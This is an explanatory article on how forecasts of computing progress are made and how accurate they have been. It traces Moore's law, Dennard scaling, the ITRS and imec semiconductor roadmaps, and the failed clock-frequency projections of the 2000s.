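# Hardware Performance Roadmaps and Long-Range Forecasts of Computing Progress

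## What do forecasts of computing progress measure?

Forecasts of computing progress are projections of how fast, cheap or efficient computers will be at a later date. Engineers and futurists have published them since the 1960s, often looking ten years ahead and sometimes much further. Chip makers use them to plan factories and time new products. Writers have also used them to estimate when events that seem to depend on having enough computing power will happen, such as a computer first beating the world chess champion or artificial intelligence reaching human level.

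Most of these projections go back in some way to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady rate. A transistor is a very small electronic switch, and a chip (or integrated circuit) is a piece of silicon that carries many of them. But a count of switches is only one measure of progress. The common ones are:

- transistors per chip;
- clock frequency, the number of cycles a processor runs each second, in hertz;
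- speed on one program, which is the time a computer takes to finish a fixed piece of work;
- peak FLOP/s, where a FLOP is one floating-point operation, an arithmetic step on numbers with a fractional part. The peak rate assumes that every arithmetic unit on the chip is busy in every cycle, which real programs seldom manage;
- price-performance, the computing rate bought per unit of money, for example FLOP/s per dollar;
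- energy efficiency, the number of operations per unit of energy.

### Different measures, different rates

These quantities have grown at very different rates. *CPU DB*, by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, describes a database of 790 processors from 17 manufacturers. In the 25 years after Intel released its 80386 processor in 1985, the transistor count of microprocessors grew about 16,000-fold, while clock frequency grew about 200-fold up to the Pentium 4 and then stagnated. A forecaster in 1985 who correctly predicted the growth in transistor count but assumed that clock frequency would grow as fast would have overestimated frequency by a factor of about 80.

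A program's speed can change even when the chip doesn't. Libquantum, a program in a standard test suite, became 18 times faster on a single Intel design because of better compilers, which translate a programmer's code into machine instructions. Clock frequency is also a poor guide to speed, because processors differ in how many instructions they complete per cycle. Ilkka Tuomi points out in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that the Intel 8088 of the first IBM personal computers needed an average of 12 cycles for one instruction, while processors of about 2002 could complete three or more instructions in one cycle. At three instructions per cycle, that is a 36-fold difference at the same frequency.

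Even a transistor count needs careful interpretation. In 1998 Intel sold a Celeron processor with 7.5 million transistors, and a couple of months later a version with 19 million. The added transistors were memory that Intel had moved onto the chip. Measures of storage progress also differ. The Computer History Museum's *2015*, an entry in its timeline of the industry, reports that the density of data on hard disks grew at about the same rate as transistor counts, while the speed of the disks, which depends on moving parts, improved much more slowly.

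Price-performance is the hardest of these to measure, because the product changes along with its price. Economists try to adjust for this by estimating what buyers pay for each feature, such as memory or processor speed, and then tracking the price of a fixed bundle of features. The result depends heavily on the method. In one set of estimates that Tuomi cites, quality-adjusted desktop prices fell 41% a year from 1994 to 1999, a rate that halves the price in 16 months. In another, personal computer prices fell about 17% a year from 1995 to 2000, which halves the price in about 45 months.

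A quantity that doubles every T years grows by a factor of 2^(1/T) each year and 2^(t/T) over t years, so growth of 41% a year is equivalent to doubling every two years. The table applies this formula to rates from the Museum (first row), Danowitz and colleagues (second row) and Tuomi (the rest).

| Quantity | Period | Change | Time to double (or, for prices, to halve) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors, largest microprocessors | 1971–2015 | +41% a year | 24 months |
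| Transistors, microprocessors since the 80386 | 25 years from 1985 | ×16,000 | 21 months |
| Instructions per second, Intel processors | first ten years from 1971 | ×10 | 36 months |
| Desktop price, adjusted for quality | 1976–1989 | −18% a year | 42 months |
| Desktop price, adjusted for quality | 1994–1999 | −41% a year | 16 months |

### Moore's two statements

*Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), the article behind Moore's law, forecast the number of components per chip that gives the lowest cost per component. Moore argued that this cost falls as more components share one piece of silicon, and rises again once the chip is so complex that defects spoil too many of the copies. The lowest-cost number was about 50 in 1965. It had been growing at "roughly a factor of two per year", and Moore projected 65,000 for 1975. He was confident of the rate over the short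 term and called the longer term "a bit more uncertain", though he saw no reason for the rate to change much in ten years.

Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, attributed a factor of about 20 in the growth since 1959 to larger chips and a factor of about 32 to finer lines. Together these give 640, but doubling every year over that period required a factor of about 65,000. He attributed the remaining factor of 100 to cleverer circuit and device design, mostly in wasting less of the chip's surface. The densest memory chips had little waste left to remove, so he allowed at most another factor of four from this source. He predicted that by the end of the decade the new slope "might approximate a doubling every two years". His figures for chip size and line width imply a slightly faster rate, because 640-fold growth in sixteen years is a doubling every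 21 months. In 2005 he gave 21 months as the rate that chips had followed since the revision.

The two statements also concern different chips. Tuomi notes that the 1965 count was for the chip with the lowest cost per component, while the 1975 count was for the most complex chips on the market. An ordinary chip can be far less complex than the most complex one. In a plot Moore published in 1979, most of Intel's recent products lay one to three orders of magnitude below his curve. The date to assign a chip is also uncertain. Memory chips holding 16 kilobits were available in 1976, but Tuomi suggests 1983 if shipment volume is used as a sign of lowest cost. If the component count doubles every two years, that seven-year difference changes it by a factor of about 11.

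### The 18-month version

The best-known form of Moore's law, a doubling every 18 months, probably came from Dave House, who spent 22 years at Intel. Moore told Gibbs in *Gordon E. Moore*, a 1997 interview, "I never said 18 months." Microprocessor Report (2005), a trade newsletter, transcribed a public event at which House explained that transistors doubling every two years had allowed microprocessor performance to double about every 18 months. Intel promoted the 18-month figure because it helped to sell processors, and people then repeated it as a statement about transistors. Moore, who was also on stage, credited House. Microprocessor Report (2004) had described the figure as a compromise between Moore's 12 and 24 months, but House's account is better evidence because he was describing his own work.

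Growth in transistor counts and clock frequency could together have produced House's figure of 18 months, although Tuomi doubts it because the frequency of desktop computers rose only about fourfold in the first decade of his data. That rise is two doublings, which with five doublings of transistor counts makes seven in ten years, or one every 17 months. But the product of the two numbers is a doubtful measure of performance, and two estimates of performance itself show slower growth than House's figure. Tuomi's data on instructions per second show a doubling in somewhat more than three years over much of the period. Danowitz and colleagues put the gain in performance over the 40 years from 1971 at more than 4 million-fold, which is a doubling every 22 months.

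People came to apply the number to more and more things. According to Tuomi, they used it for transistors on a chip in the 1980s, the power of a microprocessor at the beginning of the 1990s, and computing power at a fixed cost later that decade. Each change added a claim that needed its own evidence. A chip's processing power depends on how much work its transistors do in a given time. Computing power also depends on the rest of the machine, including its memory, connections and software, any of which can limit the processor's performance. The cost of that power depends on how markets behave as well.

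Tuomi found little support for the claim that quality-adjusted prices halve every 18 months, which would require a fall of 37% a year. In the studies available around 1990, prices fell by 20 to 30% a year, which means they halved every 37 to 23 months (Tuomi's own conversion, 45 to 32 months, is too slow). The 18-month figure also appeared in Physics Today, in the caption of a graph that showed transistor counts doubling about every 26 months, as Brenner (2001) pointed out in a letter to the magazine, *More on Moore's Law*.

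Tuomi's evidence counts heavily against an 18-month doubling time, but it doesn't support his broader conclusion that Moore's law "never was valid". Starting from the 2,250 transistors of Intel's first microprocessor in 1971, an 18-month doubling overshoots the 42 million transistors of the Pentium 4 in 2000 by about 1.4 billion. A two-year doubling overshoots by only about 10 million. Tuomi finds much slower growth within particular periods, with a doubling every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. But he fitted that trend to every version Intel sold, including the cheap ones, and for part of the period Intel put the fast memory on separate chips. Over three decades, the two-year rule matched transistor counts reasonably well, and Moore's claim was only about transistor counts.

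### What a few months are worth

A small difference in doubling time produces a large difference in a long-range forecast. Over 20 years, doubling every 18 months gives a factor of 2^(20/1.5), or about 10,300, while doubling every 24 months gives 2^10, or about 1,020. The ratio between the two forecasts is then about ten, and it doubles every six years.

In 2004, Microprocessor Report calculated how many transistors a chip would have that year under different doubling times, starting from 50 transistors in 1965. Doubling every 12 months gave 27.4 trillion, every 18 months 3.3 billion, and every 24 months 37 million. Intel's Pentium M of that year had 170 million transistors and its largest server chip had 592 million. Those counts correspond to doubling times of about 22 and 20 months, neither of which was commonly quoted.

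The error looks smaller when the forecast is a date. Suppose a task needs a thousand times more computing power than is available now, which is ten doublings. Computers reach that level after 15 years on the faster schedule and after 20 on the slower one. A millionfold increase takes 30 or 40 years. So a forecaster can be wrong tenfold about the power of a computer in a given year and still be off by only a few years in predicting when computers will reach a given level.

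### Why transistor counts once tracked speed

The habit of reading speed off a transistor count had a physical basis. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM set out rules for shrinking a transistor so that it runs faster while the power per unit of chip area stays constant. Engineers call this Dennard scaling. Moore had already written in 1965 that smaller dimensions would allow higher speed at the same power per unit area. The ideal rules, for a transistor whose length, width and thickness all shrink by a factor k, are these:

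| Quantity | Ideal change |
|---|---|
| Supply voltage | 1/k |
| Current | 1/k |
| Capacitance (charge stored per volt) | 1/k |
| Delay of one switching event | 1/k |
| Clock frequency, if delay sets it | k |
| Energy per switching event | 1/k³ |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² |
| Transistors per unit area | k² |
| Power per unit area | 1 (no change) |

The key step is to lower the voltage by the same factor, k, as the dimensions. The charge needed to switch a transistor is capacitance times voltage, so it falls by a factor of k². The current that delivers the charge falls only by a factor of k, so each switch takes 1/k of the time. The energy per switch is proportional to capacitance times the square of the voltage, so it falls by a factor of k³. Each transistor switches k times as often, so its power falls by a factor of k². Since k² times as many transistors fit in the same area, the area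 gives off as much heat as before.

When k = 1.4, roughly one generation of chip manufacturing, the same area holds twice as many transistors, each runs about 1.4 times faster, and the chip needs no better cooling. How much a single program speeds up depends on how designers use the extra transistors. Under Pollack's rule, an old rule of thumb, performance grows with the square root of a design's complexity, so doubling the transistors makes the program 1.4 times faster. Combined with the faster clock, this doubles the program's speed each time the transistor count doubles. After removing the effect of faster transistors, Danowitz and colleagues found that performance grew as the 0.37th power of the transistor count, a little below the square root. With that exponent, the program runs about 1.8 times faster after one generation.

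As long as voltage could fall as transistors shrank, a forecast of transistor counts was also a fair forecast of speed. This stopped being true in the early 2000s, when heat kept clock frequencies from rising even though transistor counts continued to grow.

### Targets, extrapolations and forecasts

Projections also differ in what their makers commit to. Suppose a chip holds one billion transistors today. Manufacturers who agree to reach 32 billion in ten years have set a target. They need not know how to reach it, and they attach no probability to success. An analyst who gets the same figure by assuming the count will keep doubling every two years has made an extrapolation, which holds if the causes of past growth continue. Someone who gives an 80% chance that the count will be between 10 and 60 billion has made a forecast with a stated uncertainty. With enough such forecasts, anyone can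 check whether about 80% of the outcomes fell inside the ranges.

Moore's law has been used as all of these, though only the first two descriptions fit it. The 1965 line was an extrapolation. Moore told Gibbs that he had no real feeling for its precision, but his argument about cost did not depend on that. His 1975 revision was better founded because it gave a reason for the slope to change, though it still had no error range. By 1997 the extrapolation had become a target, and Moore was describing how people in the industry association used the curves to draw up road maps for staying on them.

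That makes the law's record hard to interpret. Mollick (2006), a historical study of how the law became established, describes a loop in which predictions made with the law become production goals, and meeting those goals then confirms the law. If that is right, the predictions matched the outcomes partly because companies spent money to make them match. Moore spoke of a self-fulfilling prophecy in 1997, but in 2005 he doubted that the industry would have been very different without his curves. Tuomi denies that the law drove development at all and credits the unusual economic conditions in which the industry grew. The history cannot settle this because there was only one semiconductor industry. The answer matters most when someone applies the method to a quantity that no industry has organised itself to improve, because there is then less reason to expect a past trend to continue.

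Mollick also argues that Moore's law is a series of different laws, each replacing the last as the industry changed, and that the replacements made it look like a single accurate prediction. Moore's ten-year projection of 1965 and his revision of 1975 can each be tested against the chips that followed, but a fifty-year success for "Moore's law" cannot be tested in the same way, because nobody in 1965 had predicted a two-year doubling.

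## How is a semiconductor roadmap built?

The road maps that Moore mentioned in 1997 came from the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, a programme the US chip industry began in 1992. *2001 Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (Allan, Edenfeld, Joyner and colleagues, 2002) gives the programme's basic premise that smaller transistors would keep cutting the cost of each function on a chip by 25% a year, which would help the chip market grow by 15% a year. The engineers worked backwards from that premise to work out what the industry would have to be able to make, and by when, for the trend to continue.

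By 1999 the programme had become the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). For the 2001 edition, 839 experts from Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States volunteered their time. They came from chip makers, suppliers of equipment and materials, government research organisations and universities. By 2013 well over 1,000 people were taking part.

Many of the roadmap's contributors worked for competing companies, so it kept to "precompetitive" matters, the technical problems that all the companies had to solve before they could compete on products. It looked 15 years ahead. Kahng (2013), in *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap*, attributes this horizon to the time engineers need to identify a new technology and prepare it for production. The recent history of a transistor design called the forksheet suggests that 15 years is about right. The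 Belgian research centre imec introduced the design in 2017, and imec's *The near-term logic technology roadmap* proposes it for a generation of chips that the centre expects around 2030.

### Working groups, product models and red bricks

Andrew Kahng, an engineer at the University of California, San Diego, had co-chaired the ITRS design group for about a decade when he described how it worked. The group was one of 16 working groups, and others covered subjects such as lithography (printing circuit patterns on silicon with light), wiring, testing and packaging. In 2001 each of the five regions had its own group of experts for each subject and sent one or two delegates to the international group, which wrote that subject's chapter. The design group had more than 50 contributors and divided its work further. For example, Europeans handled analog and radio circuits, and Japanese members modelled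 chips that combine a whole system on one piece of silicon.

The design group first described the products that would need better technology. In 2011 it modelled six: processors for servers, desktop computers and small low-power machines, and system chips for handheld devices, game consoles and network equipment. For each one it projected the number of processor cores, the number and density of transistors, the clock frequency and the power. These models gave particular groups specific requirements to meet. For example, handheld devices run on batteries, so their chips needed transistors that leak very little current when they are off.

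The main results went into a shared table, the Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics, which all the groups used, so a change by one group affected others. In 2007, for example, the design group accepted a power limit for processors and therefore had to lower its projection of clock frequency. The group responsible for transistors could then ask for slower gains in switching speed.

The groups did much of the checking by asking each other questions. The lithography group would ask how much variation in printed features circuit designers could tolerate, and the wiring group how much current the wires had to carry. The design group got its answers by talking to designers and software makers throughout the year. Around 1998 to 2001, it had argued for putting every model on one software platform, where anyone could see how a proposed change affected the rest. Researchers built such a package,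 but by 2013 nobody maintained it.

The groups revised the roadmap regularly, and a revision could move a projected date by many years. Allan and colleagues give the example of half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next in a dense pattern of parallel lines. Memory chips had long had a smaller half-pitch than processors. The 1999 edition projected that processors would catch up in 2015, and the 2001 edition moved that date eleven years earlier, to 2004.

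Each entry in the roadmap's tables stated what the technology had to achieve in a given year. If nobody knew how to achieve it, the editors coloured the entry red, and engineers called it a red brick. The colour served as a warning and a request for research. Kahng wanted the groups to share red bricks, because engineers in several fields can often work on the same problem. For instance, signals slow down as wires get thinner. Materials scientists might find a better insulator or metal, toolmakers might align the chip's layers more accurately, or designers might divide the chip into many cores. All of these cost money, and a group that looks only at its own field can't tell which is the best use of that money.

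The model for handheld chips included a power requirement far below what known techniques could achieve. Power had to stay at about 2 watts until the end of the roadmap in 2026, while the number of logic gates (small circuits that each carry out one logical step) grew from 48.8 million to 1,995.5 million. The design group calculated that the chip used 3.5 watts in 2011 and would use 8.22 watts in 2026 even if every planned power-saving technique arrived on time. Reading the 2-watt requirement as a forecast would therefore have meant expecting about a quarter of the power that the group thought achievable with those techniques.

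### The density model in numbers

The ITRS assumed that a processor's transistor count doubles with each technology node (a generation of chip manufacturing) while the chip's area stays constant. The count doubles because lengths shrink to 0.7 times their previous value, so each transistor takes up 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of its former area, or about half. From 2009, the assumed chip area was 260 mm² for a server processor and 140 mm² for a desktop one.

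The density of logic transistors follows from the size of a NAND gate, a common logic gate that takes four transistors when it has two inputs:

D = N / (O × U), with U = A × F²

Here D is the number of transistors per unit area, N is the number of transistors in the gate, which is four, and U is the area of the gate. F is the half-pitch of the lowest layer of metal wiring. A, which the ITRS called the A-factor, is the gate's area in units of F². The design group derived a value of 175 from the layout of a typical gate. O is the overhead factor, which is needed because designers can't pack gates edge to edge across a whole chip. The group set it at 2.0, meaning that a circuit takes up twice the area of its gates alone.

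The table works this through for a half-pitch of 32 nm, chosen as an example, and for the node after it.

| Quantity | Starting node | Next node |
|---|---|---|
| Half-pitch, F | 32 nm | 22.4 nm |
| Area of a NAND gate, 175 × F² | 0.179 µm² | 0.088 µm² |
| Logic density, 4 / (2.0 × gate area) | 11.2 million per mm² | 22.8 million per mm² |
| Transistors on 260 mm², if all were logic | 2.9 billion | 5.9 billion |

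A processor also contains a lot of fast memory. The ITRS formula for memory density assumed six transistors per cell, a cell area of 60F² and an overhead factor of 1.6. At a half-pitch of 32 nm, this gives 61 million transistors per mm², about five and a half times the density of logic. A designer can therefore raise a chip's transistor count considerably by giving more of its area to memory, as Intel did with the Celeron in 1998.

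The formula contains no dates, so the timing comes from a separate assumption about how long each node lasts. The 2001 edition assumed three years, and its half-pitches for memory chips run 130, 90, 65, 45, 32 and 22 nm from 2001 to 2016. These are five steps of about 0.7, which allow a 32-fold increase in transistors at constant chip size. The industry drew up the roadmap to continue Moore's law, but Moore's 1975 rule of doubling every two years would have given about 180-fold over the same 15 years. Allan and colleagues acknowledged that processors could double their transistors only every three years after 2001.

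By 2013, Kahng could see that the model was diverging from real products. Its transistor counts were still accurate, but recent server chips had reached about 530 mm², twice the area in the model, so their average density was only about half of what the model gave. This was partly because processors now included memory controllers, graphics units and on-chip networks, which the model left out. Allan and colleagues had warned in 2002 that if design and manufacturing targets slipped, companies would come under pressure to make larger chips or add functions more slowly. Kahng's figures don't show how much of the growth in server chip area came from missed targets and how much from the extra units.

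The constants were also becoming doubtful. Chip makers were moving to transistors built as thin vertical fins, which designers can add only in whole numbers. Kahng estimated that A might fall from 175 to 162 for a logic gate and rise from 60 to 67 for a memory cell. Logic density would then be 8% higher than in the old model, and memory density 10% lower. More seriously, he wrote that the assumption of twice the density per node "may be already long past" and left open whether the industry could flourish on 1.4 times. At that rate, a chip of constant size would need two nodes to double its transistor count.

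### How a roadmap affects its own outcome

To start a new generation of chips, a manufacturer needs lithography machines, masks, materials, test equipment and design software that all work at the new dimensions, and different companies make them. A supplier that is ready years early has no customers, and one that is late can delay everyone else. A published date gives them all the same target, which makes the generation more likely to arrive on that date. Holt (2016), then head of Intel's manufacturing group, wrote in *Moore's Law* that the law had been the industry's "guiding principle" for 50 years.

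Roadmaps also directed research money. Kahng reports that government agencies and industry consortia in several countries used the ITRS to set priorities, and that academic papers often justified their subject with the words "According to the ITRS". *Scaling Logic Area With Multitier Standard Cells* likewise starts from a prediction in the ITRS's successor that chips will have several layers of transistors from 2031, then works out how much denser circuits with two or three layers could be. If such layers do arrive in the 2030s, studies prompted by the prediction will have helped bring them about.

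The roadmap's contributors knew it had this influence and used it. Kahng says his group's work included advocating for research on design software, which he thought governments and companies were underfunding. The group published a model in which designing a chip for a handheld device cost $25.7 million in 2011, and would have cost $7,708 million, about 300 times as much, without the improvements in design methods since 1993. But nobody would have designed the chip at the higher price, so the comparison can't be checked against a real project, and the group had a reason to want a large number.

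All this makes a roadmap hard to score as a prediction. In the ITRS, shared dates, research priorities and grant applications worked as parts of the loop that Mollick described for Moore's law. The strength of the effect is less clear, but it had limits, because coordination and money did not bring the power consumption of handheld chips down to the required level by 2011.

A warning, by contrast, can look wrong because people acted on it. The 2001 edition projected that processors would exceed their packages' power limits more than 25-fold by 2016 if designers kept using existing techniques. If the warning leads designers to change their methods, it has served its purpose even though the projected figure turns out to be wrong.

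Some entries were chosen for their effect on research rather than as predictions. In 2007 the design group kept a modest rise in clock frequency in its processor model, even though the frequencies of real products were already flattening. The group feared that projecting no increase would stall work on transistors and circuits that other kinds of chips needed.

A fair assessment of the roadmap would score targets with known solutions separately from red bricks, the targets that engineers had said in advance they didn't know how to meet. A miss on a target with a known solution counts against the engineers' judgement, since they presumably believed they could meet it, while a miss on a red brick counts for much less. Counting how many red bricks the industry solved on time would still help show how far a reader could rely on the roadmap's later years.

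### Who sets roadmaps now

The ITRS was already showing signs of trouble when Kahng described it. Funding and staff time had not recovered from the 2008–2009 recession. The industry was consolidating, and leading companies increasingly declined to take part because they didn't want to share competitive data. As a result, university students were "predicting" circuit layouts and transistor structures that companies had already developed. Kahng feared a vicious circle in which falling participation would make the roadmap less valuable, which would reduce participation further.

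The last edition, published in 2015, projected that by 2021 manufacturers would no longer find it economical to shrink transistors, but could probably keep increasing density by stacking them (*Transistors may stop shrinking in five years*, Physics Today, 2016). The IEEE, an international association of engineers, then took over the work with a new programme, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS).

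The IRDS has not regained its predecessor's standing. Ohara (2026), in *The Power of the GAA Structure Beyond FinFET*, a Japanese column on processors, wrote in January 2026 that the 2024 edition was still unfinished and that people in the field seldom consulted the roadmap, partly because it moved so slowly. The delay is more clearly factual than his remark about how little people use the IRDS, which is one observer's impression. Ohara also wrongly dates the end of the ITRS to 2021. He used imec's roadmap instead of the IRDS, as does much of the technology press.

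imec presents its roadmap as a plan for the next 15 to 20 years and stresses that no company could carry it out alone. Its partners include the chip makers TSMC, Intel and Samsung, and ASML, which makes lithography machines. The ITRS was a consensus that industry associations in five regions negotiated, whereas imec's roadmap sets out the technologies that one institute expects to develop with its partners.

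*Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (alwaysbecurious newsletter, 2026) describes the version that imec's chief executive presented in May 2026. This version runs from N2, the "2 nanometre" generation now in production, to A2 in about 2041. The A stands for ångström, a tenth of a nanometre, so A3 is the 0.3 nm generation. No part of the chip has the dimensions in these names. The measurements that matter are the gate pitch, which is the smallest distance between the centres of neighbouring transistor gates, and the height of a standard cell, the ready-made block from which designers assemble logic. Their product is a common stand-in for the area a piece of logic takes up.

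Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* gives both measurements for each generation. The table also shows their product and compares it with the previous generation's. The year for N2 comes from alwaysbecurious.

| Generation | Year | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Product (nm²) | Relative to previous generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 | 132 | 6,336 | – |
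| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 5,175 | 0.82 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 | 98 | 4,116 | 0.80 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 3,360 | 0.82 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 2,688 | 0.80 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 1,950 | 0.73 |

In the old ITRS model, the last column would be 0.49 in every row. Five generations would have raised density about 32-fold, while in imec's figures it rises 3.2-fold in twelve years, doubling about every seven years. This excludes any gain from stacking layers of circuits, which imec also plans, so the number of transistors in a finished package could grow faster. The names of the generations suggest far more progress than the measurements show. Going from "2 nm" to "0.3 nm" sounds like a shrink to less than a sixth of the length, but the gate pitch shrinks by only 19%.

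Most of the later gains depend on the complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET, which stacks the two types of transistor that now sit side by side in logic circuits. imec expects the design to enter the roadmap "most likely from A7 onwards", according to its article *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies*, published on 7 September 2026. imec also reports that a new manufacturing method raised the share of lower transistors that survived processing from 45% to 85% in its tests. That is a large improvement, but a commercial chip has billions of transistors, and under the ITRS convention this would hardly count as a solved problem. The European Union and six countries fund the pilot line behind this work, and the line's planners chose the CFET as one of the key technologies for extending the roadmap, so the roadmap still guides public funding as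 it did in the days of the ITRS.

Press reports disagree about when A3 is due. Tom's Hardware gives 2038, while Mujtaba's *Sub-1nm Process Technology Won't Arrive Till 2034* gives 2040, citing the Chinese outlet 36kr. imec's September article says that CFETs extend the roadmap "to at least the A3 technology node" but gives no year in its text.

The other evidence favours 2038. The account in alwaysbecurious matches Tom's Hardware on gate pitch and cell height, and it puts A2 at about 2041. An A3 in 2038 would precede A2 by three years, in line with the spacing of the other generations, whereas an A3 in 2040 would precede it by only one. Mujtaba puts A2 in 2043 and describes a chart that continues to 2046, so he may have been looking at a different imec roadmap. His article also dates A5 to 2036 in one passage and 2037 in another. He says the years mark the end of development rather than the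 start of production, but that can't explain his later dates, because development ends before production starts. If 2040 is right, density would double about every eight years instead of every seven.

The two-year disagreement is smaller than the changes imec has made to its own dates. The roadmap imec presented in Antwerp in 2022 ran to 2036, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec Presents Sub-1nm Process and Transistor Roadmap Until 2036*, and the trade magazine Bits&Chips gives that year for A2. A later version, described in PC Gamer's *New chip industry roadmap predicts true 10 nm silicon won't arrive until 2039*, moved A2 to 2039, and the May 2026 version moved it to about 2041. The expected wait for A2 therefore grew from fourteen years in 2022 to about fifteen in 2026.

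## Why did the clock-speed forecasts fail?

The ITRS forecast clock frequency much less accurately than transistor counts. Kahng's lecture slides, *ITRS-2001 Overview* (2002), give the 2001 edition's forecasts for the fastest processors: 1.7 GHz in 2001, 19.3 GHz in 2013 and 28.8 GHz in 2016. In November 2004 Intel released a Xeon processor that ran at 3.8 GHz. Almost ten years later, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014), standard commercial processors had still not doubled that frequency to 7.6 GHz. The ITRS had forecast about 20 GHz by then.

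### How the roadmap calculated frequency

A processor handles instructions in a pipeline, a series of stages like those of an assembly line. Each instruction moves forward one stage per clock cycle, so a cycle has to last long enough for the slowest stage to finish. Designers can therefore raise the clock frequency by using faster transistors or by giving each stage less to do.

According to the ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001), the chapter that set out the design group's processor model, maximum frequency had doubled with each generation of chips. Until about 2000, faster transistors and shorter pipeline stages each contributed a factor of about 1.4. Up to 2000, the roadmap's model assumed that this doubling would continue.

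To keep the two factors apart, engineers measure a clock cycle in fanout-of-4 (FO4) delays. An inverter is the simplest logic gate, which turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. The FO4 delay is the time an inverter takes to switch when its output has to drive four inverters like itself. Faster transistors shorten this delay. The number of delays in a cycle depends instead on how much work the designers put into each stage. It was about 32 in the 180 nm generation and 26 in the 130 nm generation. The frequency is then

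f = 1 / (n × t)

where n is the number of FO4 delays in a cycle and t is the length of one delay.

The design group gave three reasons why n could not keep falling. A chip can't generate clean clock pulses less than 6 to 8 FO4 delays apart. Each stage also needs a circuit to store its result until the next pulse, and the usual kind takes 2 to 3 delays. Finally, basic operations such as adding two 64-bit numbers or reading the nearest on-chip memory take long enough that the group considered 14 to 16 delays a practical minimum. In the 2001 model, n fell to 16 during the 90 nm generation and then stayed there.

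Two years later the group lowered the floor to 12. The ITRS's *System Drivers* (2003) explains that newer circuits and designs had made 10 to 12 delays look achievable. At 12, storing results takes up to a quarter of the cycle, and at 6 it would take up to half, so there was little to gain by going much lower. The change from 16 to 12 raised the attainable frequency by a third without any improvement in the transistors. (Kahng later dated the limit of 12 to 2001, but the text of the 2001 edition has 16.)

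The ITRS took one FO4 delay to be about 14 times the transistor's own delay, CV/I, where CV is the switching charge and I is the current. The table below reconstructs the 2001 forecast, with n calculated from this ratio and the transistor delays and frequencies in Kahng's slides.

| Year | Transistor delay (ps) | FO4 delay, 14 × transistor delay (ps) | Frequency (GHz) | FO4 delays per cycle, n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
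| 2001 | 1.63 | 22.8 | 1.7 | 26 |
| 2003 | 1.16 | 16.2 | 3.1 | 20 |
| 2005 | 0.86 | 12.0 | 5.2 | 16 |
| 2007 | 0.66 | 9.2 | 6.7 | 16 |
| 2010 | 0.39 | 5.5 | 11.5 | 16 |
| 2013 | 0.23 | 3.2 | 19.3 | 16 |
| 2016 | 0.16 | 2.2 | 28.8 | 16 |

From 2001 to 2005, the transistors become 1.9 times faster and the pipeline stages 1.6 times shorter, which together triple the frequency. After 2005, only the transistors improve, by about 17% a year. The calculation does not include power, so the table shows how fast a processor could run if its designers could ignore heat.

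### The revisions

The roadmap's near-term figures went up even though it had set a minimum for n, which should have made it more cautious. *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (Robertson, 2001) reported that the 1999 edition had projected 2.1 GHz for 2001 and 4.15 GHz for 2005. The 2001 edition raised the 2005 figure to 5.2 GHz. *Clock Distribution in Microprocessors* (Young, 2005), a lecture, gives the frequencies of actual processors as 2.0 GHz in 2001 and 3.8 GHz in 2005. The 1999 projection for 2005 was therefore 9% too high, and the 2001 projection was 37% too high despite drawing on two more years of data.

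The next cut came six years later. According to the ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2007), the 2005 edition still projected that frequency would grow by 17% a year through 2022, the same rate as transistor speed. The 2007 edition lowered this to about 8% to reflect the recent slowdown and a limit of 200 watts per chip (Kahng puts the limit at 130 watts). Kahng reports that the slower clock allowed the group responsible for transistors to relax its target for annual growth in transistor speed from 17% to 13%. During the 2009–2011 revision, that group found that even 13% would make the transistors leak too much current, and the likely growth in frequency fell to 4% a year.

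We can compare the effects of these revisions by starting each from the 4.7 GHz that the 2007 edition gave for 2007. If frequency grows at a yearly rate g, it reaches 4.7 × (1 + g)^15 GHz by 2022.

| Growth per year | Edition | Growth over 15 years | Frequency in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 2001 and 2005 | 10.5-fold | 50 GHz |
| 8% | 2007 | 3.2-fold | 15 GHz |
| 4% | 2011 | 1.8-fold | 8.5 GHz |

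The 2007 edition forecast 14.3 GHz for 2022, based on growth of slightly below 8% a year. Intel's fastest desktop processor of 2022, the Core i9-13900K, reached 5.8 GHz, and only in short bursts. Going from 4.7 to 5.8 GHz in fifteen years takes growth of 1.4% a year. Each revision moved the roadmap closer to what happened, but even the last revision's growth rate was almost three times that.

### Why heat stopped the clock

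When a circuit switches, it charges and discharges a small capacitance and turns the energy into heat. The power this uses is

P = αCV²f

Here C is the total capacitance of the circuits, V is the supply voltage, f is the clock frequency and α is the share of the capacitance that switches in an average cycle. Voltage matters most because it is squared.

The ITRS engineers noted in 2001 that the industry had not been following Dennard's rules. In each generation, voltage had been falling to only 0.85 times its previous value instead of 0.7, while frequency doubled instead of rising 1.4-fold. Transistors switch faster at higher voltage, so designers had been accepting higher power use to gain speed. The table shows the consequences for a fixed area of chip, with α constant. Its last column shows what happens if designers freeze both voltage and frequency.

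| Change per generation | Ideal scaling | Actual practice to 2001 | Voltage and frequency frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of transistors | ×2 | ×2 | ×2 |
| Capacitance per transistor | ×0.7 | ×0.7 | ×0.7 |
| Voltage squared | ×0.49 | ×0.72 | ×1 |
| Frequency | ×1.4 | ×2 | ×1 |
| Power per unit area | about ×1 | about ×2 | ×1.4 |

At the rates of the 1990s, the heat from each square millimetre of a chip doubled every generation. This could continue only while chips were cool enough to tolerate the increase. Once voltage stops falling, each generation of chips runs hotter even at the same clock speed, unless a smaller share of the transistors switches at any one time.

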